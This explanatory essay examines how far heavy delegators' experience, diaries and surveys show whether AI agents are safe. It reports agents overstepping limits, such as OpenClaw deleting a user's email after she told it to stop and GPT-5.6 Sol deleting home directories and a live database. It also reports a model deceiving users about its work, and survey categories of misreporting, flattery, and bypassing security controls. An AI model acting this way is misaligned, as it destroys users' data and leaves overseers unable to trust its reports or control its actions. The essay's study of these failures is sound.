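# What Heavy Delegators to AI Agents Can and Cannot Reveal About Safety

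## Heavy delegation and the safety claims it could support

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. A chatbot can draft a complaint to the electricity company, but an agent with access to the mailbox can also send it and book the engineer. To delegate is to hand over a task together with the authority to make the choices it involves. Most people delegate to agents a little at a time. Heavy delegators give an agent broad, standing authority over their work or private life and review few of its actions beforehand.

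Heavy delegators' experience is an obvious source of evidence on whether AI agents are safe, since they use agents regularly. But "safe" covers several different claims, and a year of satisfied use may be evidence for one of them and not for another.

### What makes delegation heavy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it grows with the tools available. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask has the reverse. The essay ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through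 collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Heavy delegators are at or near the observer end, and so in practice are approvers who click yes without reading.

Heavy use is different from heavy delegation. A programmer may have an agent write code eight hours a day inside a sandbox (a closed environment that limits which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach) and read every change before it is used anywhere else. She uses the agent heavily but delegates little to it. A man who told his agent in March to pay any bill under $500, and has barely opened the app since, has delegated much more.

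Four features separate the two. One is breadth of authority, meaning how many accounts the agent can access and how many kinds of decision it can make. OpenAI's dots, always-on agents that launched in September 2026, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Another is standing permission, meaning whether the authority lapses when the task ends or continues until somebody withdraws it. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advertises assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities", which is standing permission.

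Another feature is how the user reviews the agent's actions. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and in one of OpenAI's examples, the agent starts a refund request only after the user agrees. Full auto-approve, at the other extreme, lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. Reading a log afterwards is a weaker form of review because it can catch a mistake only after it happens. How much that matters depends on the last feature, which is whether the action can be undone. A ruined calendar takes half an hour to fix. Nobody can unsend an email, and a bank transfer may be recoverable for a day or two if the sender notices in time.

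These features come in degrees, with no agreed threshold. Whether an agent's actions can be reversed largely determines how much a mistake will harm a heavy delegator, but reversibility is not part of the definition.

### A running example, and how common it is

Ruth, a hypothetical freelance translator, has an agent that controls her email, calendar, files and a payment card. It answers routine client messages, moves appointments, files contracts and pays bills. It does about thirty tasks a day, two of them payments. She approves nothing beforehand, and in the evening she skims a summary that the agent writes.

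Ruth is a realistic example. When OpenClaw, a free program that gives an existing AI model control of a computer, spread in early 2026, people left it running day and night and had it send their email, manage their calendars and check them in for flights. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a friend of the writer who planned to give his agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit "as an experiment". The article advised treating the program like a new hire, with minimal permissions and close supervision until it had earned trust, a stage Ruth has either skipped or considers finished.

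By the autumn such arrangements no longer required any technical skill. Meta released Muse, a consumer agent that browses, sends email and books travel, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, that a quarter of adopters used it daily, and that shopping was the most common use, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He also said that connecting the agent to email and calendars was among the popular uses, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus. They can now sign in to websites with stored passwords but still need the user's approval for purchases through the company's Wallet feature, according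 to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

Those figures count users, and surveys disagree even on how many there are. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 people by the public relations firm Channel V Media, which put the share of US adults using agentic AI at 8%. Five months later, the fraud-prevention company SEON put the share using an agent *every week* at 68%, based on a survey of 2,026 people, according to *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026). Muse and dots arrived in between, but ten million people are only about 4% of American adults, too few to explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from what respondents took the word "agent" to mean. Rijo notes that Channel V Media did not disclose how it defined the term for them. Both firms also sell services that the findings help to advertise.

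Survey questions about giving up control are more relevant to Ruth. In a survey by the consultancy Accenture, one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval (Hale, 2026, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*). Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had asked for. One in ten may well overstate how many people delegate this much, since those who say they trust an agent may not actually give it their card. Ruth belongs to a minority, probably a small one, within a user base that has grown very quickly.

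### Four claims

Suppose someone worries that Ruth's agent will pay a forged invoice. That would be a delegation failure, in which an agent carries out a delegated task differently than the user expected. One could make at least four different claims about this failure.

| Claim | In Ruth's case | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the harm can happen | An agent with these permissions can pay a forged invoice | One well-documented event |
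| Rate: how often it happens | Agents like hers pay a forgery about once in 5,000 payments | A count of events and a count of payments |
| Causal: delegating produced it | Ruth would have kept her money had she paid her own bills | A comparison with similar people, or similar weeks, without the agent |
| Absence: it does not happen, or happens less often than some limit | Agents like hers pay a forgery less than once in 100,000 payments | A very large number of payments, with somebody checking them |

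One paid forgery is enough to prove the existence claim, but no number of legitimate payments can prove that forgeries are never paid. Serious absence claims therefore always include a limit.

Evidence for the existence claim does not establish the causal one, though people tend to treat it as if it does. People pay forged invoices too. If Ruth would have fallen for one in 4,000 and her agent falls for one in 5,000, delegating has made her slightly safer, even though the agent now pays every forgery in her records. A collection of agent incidents cannot show this because it leaves out what would have happened without delegation.

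### The denominator

The part of a rate that people leave out is the denominator, the number of users, tasks or days over which someone counted the incidents. Without it, readers can't tell whether "three hundred people complained" describes a very bad result or a very good one.

The choice of denominator can greatly change how safe an agent appears. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, in The Information, cites internal data from October 2026 showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Zuckerberg put the number who had ever set up an agent at over 10 million. If Muse made 300 wrong purchases in a week, the rate would be about 3 per 100,000 people who had ever set up an agent, 7.5 per 100,000 who used it that week, and 10 per 100,000 who prompted it. Using only accurate figures, a company could make its error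 rate look less than a third as high by counting people who had stopped using the product.

The unit matters as much. Suppose Ruth's agent makes one bad payment a year. That can be reported as one in 10,950 tasks, one in 730 payments, or one per user per year, and the first sounds the safest. Across ten thousand users like Ruth, it is about 27 bad payments a day. For a harm that only a payment can cause, payments are the sensible denominator, because including thousands of calendar changes only makes the rate look lower.

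### Why a happy user is not yet a safe one

In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, an executive coach, credits her agent with saving her about 40 minutes of phone calls and recovering $250 on returns she would otherwise have skipped. There is no reason to doubt these benefits, but they don't measure whether the agent is safe.

Ruth could have the same pleasant experience whether or not delegating is a good bargain for her. Suppose it saves her an hour a day, worth $40 to her, and carries a 1 in 5,000 chance each day of a $100,000 loss, perhaps from leaking a client's contract. The risk costs her an average of $20 a day, so delegating is a good bargain. If the loss were $300,000, the average cost would be $60 a day and the bargain would be bad. In both cases, her chance of getting through a whole year without the loss is (1 − 1/5,000)^365, or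 about 93%. Of a hundred people in her position, roughly 93 would report the same pleasant experience after a year, whichever loss they were risking.

A satisfied user may also be mistaken about what happened. OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The company launched dots on an earlier model that it considers much better aligned. Still, the example is uncomfortable for anyone who, like Ruth, knows about the day's work only from the agent's own summary, because their satisfaction depends partly on that summary.

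### Three kinds of harm

The harm people usually have in mind is to the delegator, who could lose money, private data, work or reputation, and it need not start with a fault in the agent. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert who declines to give commercial agents his email or bank details, says in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that outsiders could exploit an agent, or that it could go beyond what its user told it to do. Ruth also takes on a privacy risk even when nothing goes wrong because, as Bisaha (2026) observes in *AI agents can save you money*, getting the most out of agents means handing more private information to technology companies with a mixed record of looking after it.

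Other harm falls on third parties. The leaked contract belongs to Ruth's client, who never agreed to let an agent read it and may not know that one did. A stranger might receive an insulting reply, or a small restaurant might hold an extra table because the agent booked twice. Surveys of delegators will mostly miss this harm, because Ruth can report it only if she hears about it, and she has less reason to look for it than for money missing from her own bank account.

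The third kind is slow change in the delegator's own skill and judgement. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of US users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In it, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt they were being lazy or taking shortcuts at least some of the time. These are people's impressions of themselves, and they concern chatbots. Agents may have a stronger effect because they carry out tasks as well as drafting text, but this is only a plausible guess. This harm is hard to study because it happens gradually. If Ruth slowly lost her ability to judge a contract, no incident report would record it, and only repeated tests of her skill could show the decline. It also makes the other harms more likely, because a person who can no longer do the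 work is worse at checking it.

### For and against looking at these users

Heavy delegators are worth studying because they have real money and clients at stake, with Muse purchases averaging over $200. They also use agents over long periods, which a short test can't reproduce. A permission that Ruth granted in the spring still operates in December, when she has forgotten it and her circumstances have changed. Finally, heavy delegators run into a wider variety of situations than any team of testers will think of. Four thousand apps make almost eight million possible pairs, even before counting Ruth's odd filing habits or a swindler who has worked out that software answers her mail.

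However, heavy delegators are few, which makes rare problems much harder to find. They are also unusual. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports that experience with AI and pressure in daily life predict who is ready to hand over control first. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because experienced users may avoid trouble that would catch a beginner, while harried users may overlook it. Those who keep using an agent are a still more selected group. The market researcher Sensor Tower estimated that only 30% of Muse's US users were still using it after seven days (EconoTimes, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026), and studying only those who remain would miss people who left after a bad week. The selection problem may ease somewhat as agents reach people who did not seek them out; dots are already on by default in ChatGPT's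 Enterprise plan.

The hardest objection to answer is that heavy delegators see little of what their agents do. A laboratory keeps records and knows what the right outcome was, while Ruth has only the evening summary. She counts as a heavy delegator because she reviews so little, so the people most exposed to delegation failures are also badly placed to notice them. Her case can still support an existence claim. If her bank confirms that the agent paid a forged invoice, then agents can pay forged invoices, however unusual Ruth may be. But it is weak support for an absence claim, because when Ruth says nothing went wrong, she can only mean that she didn't see anything go wrong.

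## Single cases: what users' own accounts establish

People who have never used an AI agent mostly know agents from stories, such as a columnist's account of a week with one, a blogger's account of six months, or a screenshot of an agent erasing somebody's files. A single good anecdote can show that a kind of harm is possible, and sometimes it also explains how the harm came about. How much an anecdote shows depends a lot on what the user had allowed the agent to do.

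### Diaries

In November 2024 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times published *I Took a 'Decision Holiday' and Put A.I. in Charge of My Life*. For a week she used two dozen AI tools for daily tasks and nearly 100 decisions, including her family's meals, her haircut and the color of her office. She found that the tools decided faster than she would have and made no terrible mistakes, though she was happy to take back control. But she delegated very little, because the tools were mostly chatbots and she carried out their decisions herself. ChatGPT made up the name of the paint it chose, Secluded Woods, which didn't matter because Hill had the sample in front of her, but it would have been a problem for an agent ordering the paint by name.

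*6 Months of OpenClaw* (Lex, 2026) is a more recent and very favorable account. Lex has used the program every day since January. It logs his meals and weight, writes him a morning brief, reminds him of birthdays and keeps track of tradespeople and vet's notes. He no longer pays bills late. His main complaints are that he is more tied to his phone and that new software breaks often. He also mentions that his OpenClaw "hasn't gone rogue".

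Lex gives the agent read-only access to his email, finances and investments, so it can't send an email in his name or move his money. It can write to his notes, but version control preserves the older versions, and he periodically reviews the changes. "I'm not comfortable having an agent do things on my behalf," he writes. By the definition used here, he is a heavy user but a light delegator. His six good months are evidence that an agent with these permissions can be useful, but they provide almost no evidence about Ruth's agent, which can send messages and make payments. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave the same program access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), he says it bombarded him and his wife with more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

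Lex's account also shows that a diary is weak evidence of cause. He has lost about 14 kg since he began tracking his weight in late 2025, but he had already lost some of that weight when he installed OpenClaw in January. He was also eating about 500 calories a day less than he burned. The agent may have helped him maintain that deficit, but a notebook might have done the same.

Some favorable accounts involve real authority to act. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, had an agent arrange a dry-cleaning pickup. It emailed the cleaner, agreed on a time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when the job was complete. This account, too, supports only the existence claim that an agent can finish such an errand across several systems. Greenstein still thought OpenClaw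 "shouldn't feel safe for most people".

Priyanka Desai (2026), in *My AI agent is making me lamer*, gives a mixed account. Her inbox is nearly always empty, her appointments get made, and her agents have found outings she and her husband enjoyed. But she has never felt less interesting. She expected to spend the saved time on art, magazines and odd corners of the internet, and instead finds herself asking the agent about discounts at 10pm. This resembles the slow change in skill and judgement described earlier, which a diary can at least hint at. However, it is one person's impression over a few months, and she says she may be unusual in other ways.

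One of the agents Desai describes is Instinct, which users instruct by text message. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, includes accounts from two other Instinct users on its page *AI agent system users*. One reported that Instinct sent an email from her account without approval, and the other that it summarized her old emails after she had disconnected its access to Google. These accounts don't contradict Desai's, since an agent can empty one person's inbox for months and still send an unapproved email for somebody else.

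### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 PM she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one labeled a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

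Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but she could not have discovered the problem there however long she tested, because compaction was not an issue at that size.

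Her explanation covers the lost instruction but not the agent's failure to stop. The model may have received her messages and carried on, or the program may have held them until the current run of commands finished, so the model didn't see them in time. These look the same from a phone, but the first calls for better training and the second for a stop button that works outside the model. A full log of when each message reached the model would show which happened.

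Accounts of the damage differ as well. Goldman writes that the agents deleted her entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's headline describes only an attempt to delete them. The screenshot is good evidence that the agent acted against her instruction and continued after she told it to stop, but poor evidence of how much she permanently lost, particularly since an email moved to the trash is usually recoverable for a while.

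### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

Five months later several users reported a worse kind of loss, and in this case the developer had published a warning beforehand.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, with Sol as the strongest of three models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published that day, describes a test of whether the model completes tasks without overwriting other data. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be cautious. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, and Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites.

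OpenAI also cut off real coding sessions by its own staff partway through and had each model continue from the same point, while another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor then graded the behavior from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol showed grade 3 behavior more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored actual internal use. It described the absolute rates as low and advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long sessions.

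One example in the card closely resembles what followed. An employee authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) by name. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work may have been lost.

On 10 July Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder, was running Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He had chosen "ultra" mode, which lets the system delegate work to submodels, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). During a cleanup task, one of these submodels ran a command to permanently delete everything in his home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. It had deleted most of his files before he stopped it, according to the AI Incident Database's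 *Incident 1671*. His post about the incident drew 4.5 million views.

Another developer, Joey Kudish, said Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting his home directory. He recovered from backups (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*).

On 13 July Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost the contents of a live database. He had asked Sol for made-up records for local testing. The agent ran the project's test suite and then a cleanup, which emptied the table of users and the tables linked to it. The project's settings listed the live database's address as the test database's. This weakens the evidence that delegating caused the harm, because a human colleague who ran the same tests could well have emptied the same database, although Lemos hadn't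 asked the agent to run them.

OpenAI explained the deletions on 16 July, in a statement that Willison quotes. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or the auto review feature. The model would try to point $HOME, the setting that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder. It would then make what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and delete the real home directory instead.

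OpenAI added that such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. It promised to steer users toward safer permission settings and to add safeguards. OpenAI later instructed Codex not to reuse system settings such as $HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletion commands and gave the models further safety training, according to a summary in Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*.

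### What the users added

OpenAI knew before Shumer's account that Sol could delete things nobody had asked it to delete. It had already published an example, along with evidence that the problem had grown since GPT-5.5.

Users' reports helped mainly by leading OpenAI to the mechanism, a confusion over $HOME. Engineers can block that specific error, but a general warning that a model is sometimes careless with data gives them little to repair. User feedback had helped OpenAI in this way before. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's review of complaints about an earlier model, found that when the model failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could lose work if something interrupted it halfway.

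Users also showed that the harm occurred outside the company. The system card had cautioned that its simulation measured risk inside OpenAI and did not directly measure safety elsewhere. Users' accounts also explain why people turn the protections off, which a developer's tests would probably miss. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone who lost about 240 GB says he had switched on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without a workaround. Advice to use the safe setting will have limited effect if that setting gets in the way of ordinary work.

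Fixing the $HOME problem would not have prevented Lemos's data loss, which came from a wrong database address. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, concludes from the deletions that a sandbox was always necessary. That seems right for Shumer, but a sandbox would have protected Lemos only if it also blocked the connection to his live database.

Willison (2025) records a December 2025 case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac because a deletion command contained a stray symbol for the home directory. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped all 22 tables of a live database because it had supplied that database's address where the software expected a disposable one. In September another Claude Code user reported that a sub-agent had followed folder links out of an isolated copy and into the live project. In each case a name or link led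 to something other than what the agent was supposed to be deleting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are unlikely to share a single bug, but comparing cases suggests that they may share a tendency to delete before checking where a name leads, which one case alone would not have suggested.

According to the user's unverified account, the September agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. That is more than 450 files a second, so even an attentive user could have saved only part of the project by pressing stop.

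### Why one case gives no rate

These events show that agents sometimes delete files they shouldn't, but it is hard to estimate even a rough rate from viral posts.

Suppose people run a million full-access sessions in the week after a release, and one session in 100,000 ends in a wiped home directory. The expected number of losses is ten, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. If the rate were one in 1,000 instead, the expected number would be a thousand, and the chance of at least one would be practically 100%. A reader who sees one frightening post about a wiped directory has learned of an event that was almost certain at either rate, so the post gives almost no reason to prefer one rate over the other.

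Readers heard about Shumer's session because it went wrong, so the loss is not strong evidence for the higher rate. It would be if somebody had chosen the session in advance, because a loss would then be a hundred times more probable under the higher rate than under the lower one.

The number of reports carries a little more information, since a thousand losses should produce more complaints than ten. But most people who lose files don't post about it, and most posts get little attention. OpenAI's "a handful" is a count of the reports it investigated, with no denominator, so the cases can neither confirm nor refute its claim that such losses are "extremely rare." An end to the posts wouldn't show that the fix worked either, because users may have become warier of full access or journalists may have lost interest.

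### What makes a case strong

A strong case report lets a stranger work out what happened without trusting the person telling it, so the most useful thing it can contain is the complete log. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* points out that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, but not why the agent did it or what the user wanted. Codex can also export the user's prompts, the decisions to approve or refuse an action, and the results of each tool. With these, an investigator could tell whether Yue's agent had lost her instruction or had kept it and acted against it.

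Screenshots are weaker, because the user chooses where to crop them. An agent's confession is weaker still, because the agent writes it after the event and may be wrong about the cause or simply agree with an angry user. Lemos posted one in which Sol wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". The Claude Code confession of December 2025 is better evidence because it quotes the command that caused the damage from the log, which a reader can check without relying on the model's account of itself.

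A user's report should also state the agent's permissions, since they determine what could have gone wrong. Lex does this carefully. Desai mentions teaching an agent her calendar and inbox, but a reader can't tell which actions needed her approval. The model version matters because a program like OpenClaw can run on many models, and users change them. Lex moved from GPT-5.4 to the GPT-5.6 family partway through his six months, so his diary alone covers at least two agents. Yue's posts, as Willison quotes them, name the program but not the model.

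Reproduction is the hardest requirement. Models don't give the same output every time, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 0.1% chance of recurring in ten more runs. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000. If a skeptic reruns Shumer's cleanup over an afternoon and loses nothing, that is therefore very little evidence against Shumer's account.

A better approach is to start just before the mistake, as OpenAI's simulation does when it continues a real session from a fixed point. An investigator could restore the session to just after the agent redirected $HOME and let it continue a thousand times in a sandbox. If the error appeared in, say, one run out of fifty, that would confirm the mechanism, but the rate would apply only to sessions that had already reached that point.

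An account is also more credible when someone with a reason to deny it confirms it. OpenAI had no commercial interest in announcing that its new model deleted customers' files, so its admission makes the pattern much more credible than any number of posts could. Yue is also believable, because an alignment researcher gains little from admitting to a "rookie mistake".

### Writing for an audience

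Diarists write for readers who like a story. In a viral post that Goldman quotes, Peter Diamandis describes waking up to find that his agent had done eight hours of work, and says he felt withdrawal when his Mac mini was offline for six hours. Shumer's post went viral for the opposite reason. Lex's finding that the agent is useful but somewhat unreliable is probably closer to most people's experience than either, but it is unlikely to be shared 4 million times.

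Writing for an audience also changes the experiment. Hill told the chatbots that she was a journalist conducting an experiment, which may have made some of their answers more careful. *I Let AI Take Over My Life* recounts how Joanna Stern, a technology journalist, spent a year letting AI and robots take over as much of her life as she could for a book. Someone writing a book has a reason to try things she would otherwise leave alone, and to keep going when an ordinary user would give up. Because she needs material, she also pays more attention than a heavy delegator like Ruth, who barely looks. Diaries may therefore record more small failures than Ruth would notice, and fewer large ones than she would suffer, since someone taking notes can step in early.

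Money can bias an account in a more predictable direction. A company that offers writers free or early access can choose who gets it, and a writer who hopes to be invited again has a reason to write favorably. Lex pays for his own $20 subscription. Desai tells her readers that the cousin who introduced her to these tools works for a company that makes them, which readers need to know and could not find out themselves. Such ties matter most for statements like "it feels like magic" and least for logged commands, whose effects don't depend on who pays.

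## Surveys and interviews with people who delegate

Survey researchers can ask everyone the same questions, including people whose agents have never done anything worth posting about, so they can calculate what share of respondents report a failure. But respondents can only report failures they noticed and still remember, and the most thorough study so far suggests they remember rather few.

### What people complain about

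In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) tried to find every kind of delegation failure that users describe. They collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about coding tools, agents and language models. The lead author read posts until 15 from each community had described a failure, and the team sorted those 120 posts into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that fit none of these categories, until a round found nothing new. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups.

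The list covers only an agent's conduct, so trying and failing to fix a bug doesn't count as a delegation failure, but falsely reporting that the bug is fixed does. Of the failures in the posts, 29% concerned stopping and resources, as when an agent ran on without making progress, wasted money or quit early. In another 27%, the agent ignored instructions or strayed from what the user expected. Agents misreported something in 17% and misjudged the limits of their authority in 16%. The rest were mostly problems of manner, such as flattery, along with exposed private information and agents that passed a check without doing the task behind it.

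A language model sorted the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. That is 2.7% of the total, but it isn't a failure rate, because the collection also includes tutorials, announcements and general chat, and nobody knows how many tasks the writers had delegated. The researchers also tuned the model to avoid false alarms, and on a test sample it missed about a third of the failures that human readers had found. They wanted to learn what kinds of failure exist, and the collection is very good for that.

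It is less useful for showing change over time. The share of failures in which agents ignored instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Agents may have become more obedient, but the share would also have fallen if people had complained more about other problems, and the share of complaints about stopping and resources did grow.

### What people remember

In July and August 2026 Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who typically delegated to an agent at least once a day. Each participant first described, without help, a time when an agent had let them down. Each then read about five of the 23 categories, each with a short realistic story, and said whether each kind of failure had ever happened to them.

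Only 36 of the 73 participants named a specific delegation failure without prompting, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read the stories, each category was recognized from experience by at least one person.

The researchers compared these answers using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings of the same items are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The number of people who had experienced a category had almost no correlation with how often people recalled it unaided (−0.06) or how often it appeared on Reddit (0.03).

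| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Agrees with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologizes too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Few people post about an agent flattering them, though they do post when one burns through their monthly allowance. In the survey, none of the 73 respondents mentioned flattery unprompted, even though 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

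The correlations are rough because there are only 23 categories to rank, so a true correlation of about 0.3 could still produce a result near zero. Recall may therefore carry a little information, but asking heavy delegators what has gone wrong lately is not enough to estimate how common a failure is. Ruth, the translator whose agent runs her email and pays her bills, might honestly answer "nothing much" and then recognize three of the stories.

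Prompting people with a story can remind them of something that happened, but it can also persuade them that something similar must have happened, and nobody checked the answers against logs. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters. One rater in 14 is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 34%. Nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering and another third in research, so the results may not apply to people who use agents to shop and book travel.

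The answers also don't give a rate per task, because the question was whether a failure had *ever* happened. Suppose every respondent had delegated one task a day for a year. For 11 in 17 of them to have seen an agent run on without progress, it would have to happen about once in 350 tasks. If they had delegated thirty tasks a day, as Ruth does, the same result would fit an agent thirty times more reliable, with one such failure in about 10,500 tasks.

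### Serious failures are hard to notice

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. They considered bypassing a security control and exposing private information the most serious, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, so the failures they rated more serious were generally those they rated harder to notice. This may be partly because a failure seems worse when nobody would catch it in time.

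This makes the low numbers at the bottom of the table hard to interpret. More people tended to report experiencing the failures that were easier to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46). Agents may flatter people more often than they leak their data, but a participant whose agent had leaked something without their knowledge would have answered "no". If agents had exposed private information belonging to seven of the 14 raters and only one had noticed, the survey would have produced the same figure of one in 14.

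Surveys of heavy delegators are weakest on the harms that matter most for safety. They can show that agents commonly flatter people or get stuck in loops, but even a survey with many satisfied users can't show that agents rarely leak contracts unless somebody also checks what the agents sent.

### Twenty newcomers and an email

People who are new to agents notice different things. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who had all used ChatGPT but never OpenClaw. Each student gave OpenClaw five tasks in the same order: find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two busy days, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The documents were fictitious, and the email went to a test account.

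The researchers studied what they call delegation regret, which is regret that the agent acted without authorization, rather than regret that it made a mistake. They inferred it when a student rated the result as successful but wrote about feeling uncomfortable that the agent had gone ahead without asking. They didn't ask students to rate their regret directly.

Students wanted the agent to check with them before acting much more for the email (4.65 out of 5) than for any other task (2.85 at most). They also trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the other tasks. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The researchers classified the assignment check as higher-stakes, but students didn't react to it this way, probably because the agent only named a file and the student could look at it before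 submitting anything.

Regret therefore seems to have followed unapproved actions much more than wrong output. The schedule task showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The schedule was useful, but eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them.

Whether the agent exceeded its authority is less clear, because the task was to write *and send* the email. One student conceded this, writing "Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email", but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. The agent had followed the instruction, and the students discovered afterwards that they had wanted a condition they never stated. Something similar could happen to Ruth, who months ago gave her agent permission to answer clients and didn't picture every email that would cover.

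Output quality may also have contributed. Students rated the email's success at 3.70, the lowest of the five tasks, so some of them presumably disliked what it said. The researchers also asked after each task what had been most confusing or risky about it, and an email that nobody had read is the obvious answer. The tasks always came in the same order, so some of the reaction may have been surprise at the first task in which the agent contacted anybody. The gap is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but a study that showed a preview only some of the time would be much more convincing.

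### Experienced users worry less

Among the 73 experienced users, those who had encountered a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on the five-point scale than those who had only imagined it and thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar attitude in 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw from January to April 2026. After a failure, people tended to change the model or the host, or to expect less of the agent, and kept delegating. Some gave it more access even when nothing had gone wrong. One was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital". Another wanted it to stop asking permission for things the user had already told it to do, which is almost the opposite of what the students wanted.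 When people wrote about risk, they mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered.

The newcomers and veterans are different people, though. The students might have become just as relaxed after six months with OpenClaw, or they might never have opened it again. Someone who gives up on the program also has little reason to keep posting about it. Pochampally and colleagues propose following users over time to see whether the regret fades. Until someone does, the contrast between newcomers and veterans is only suggestive.

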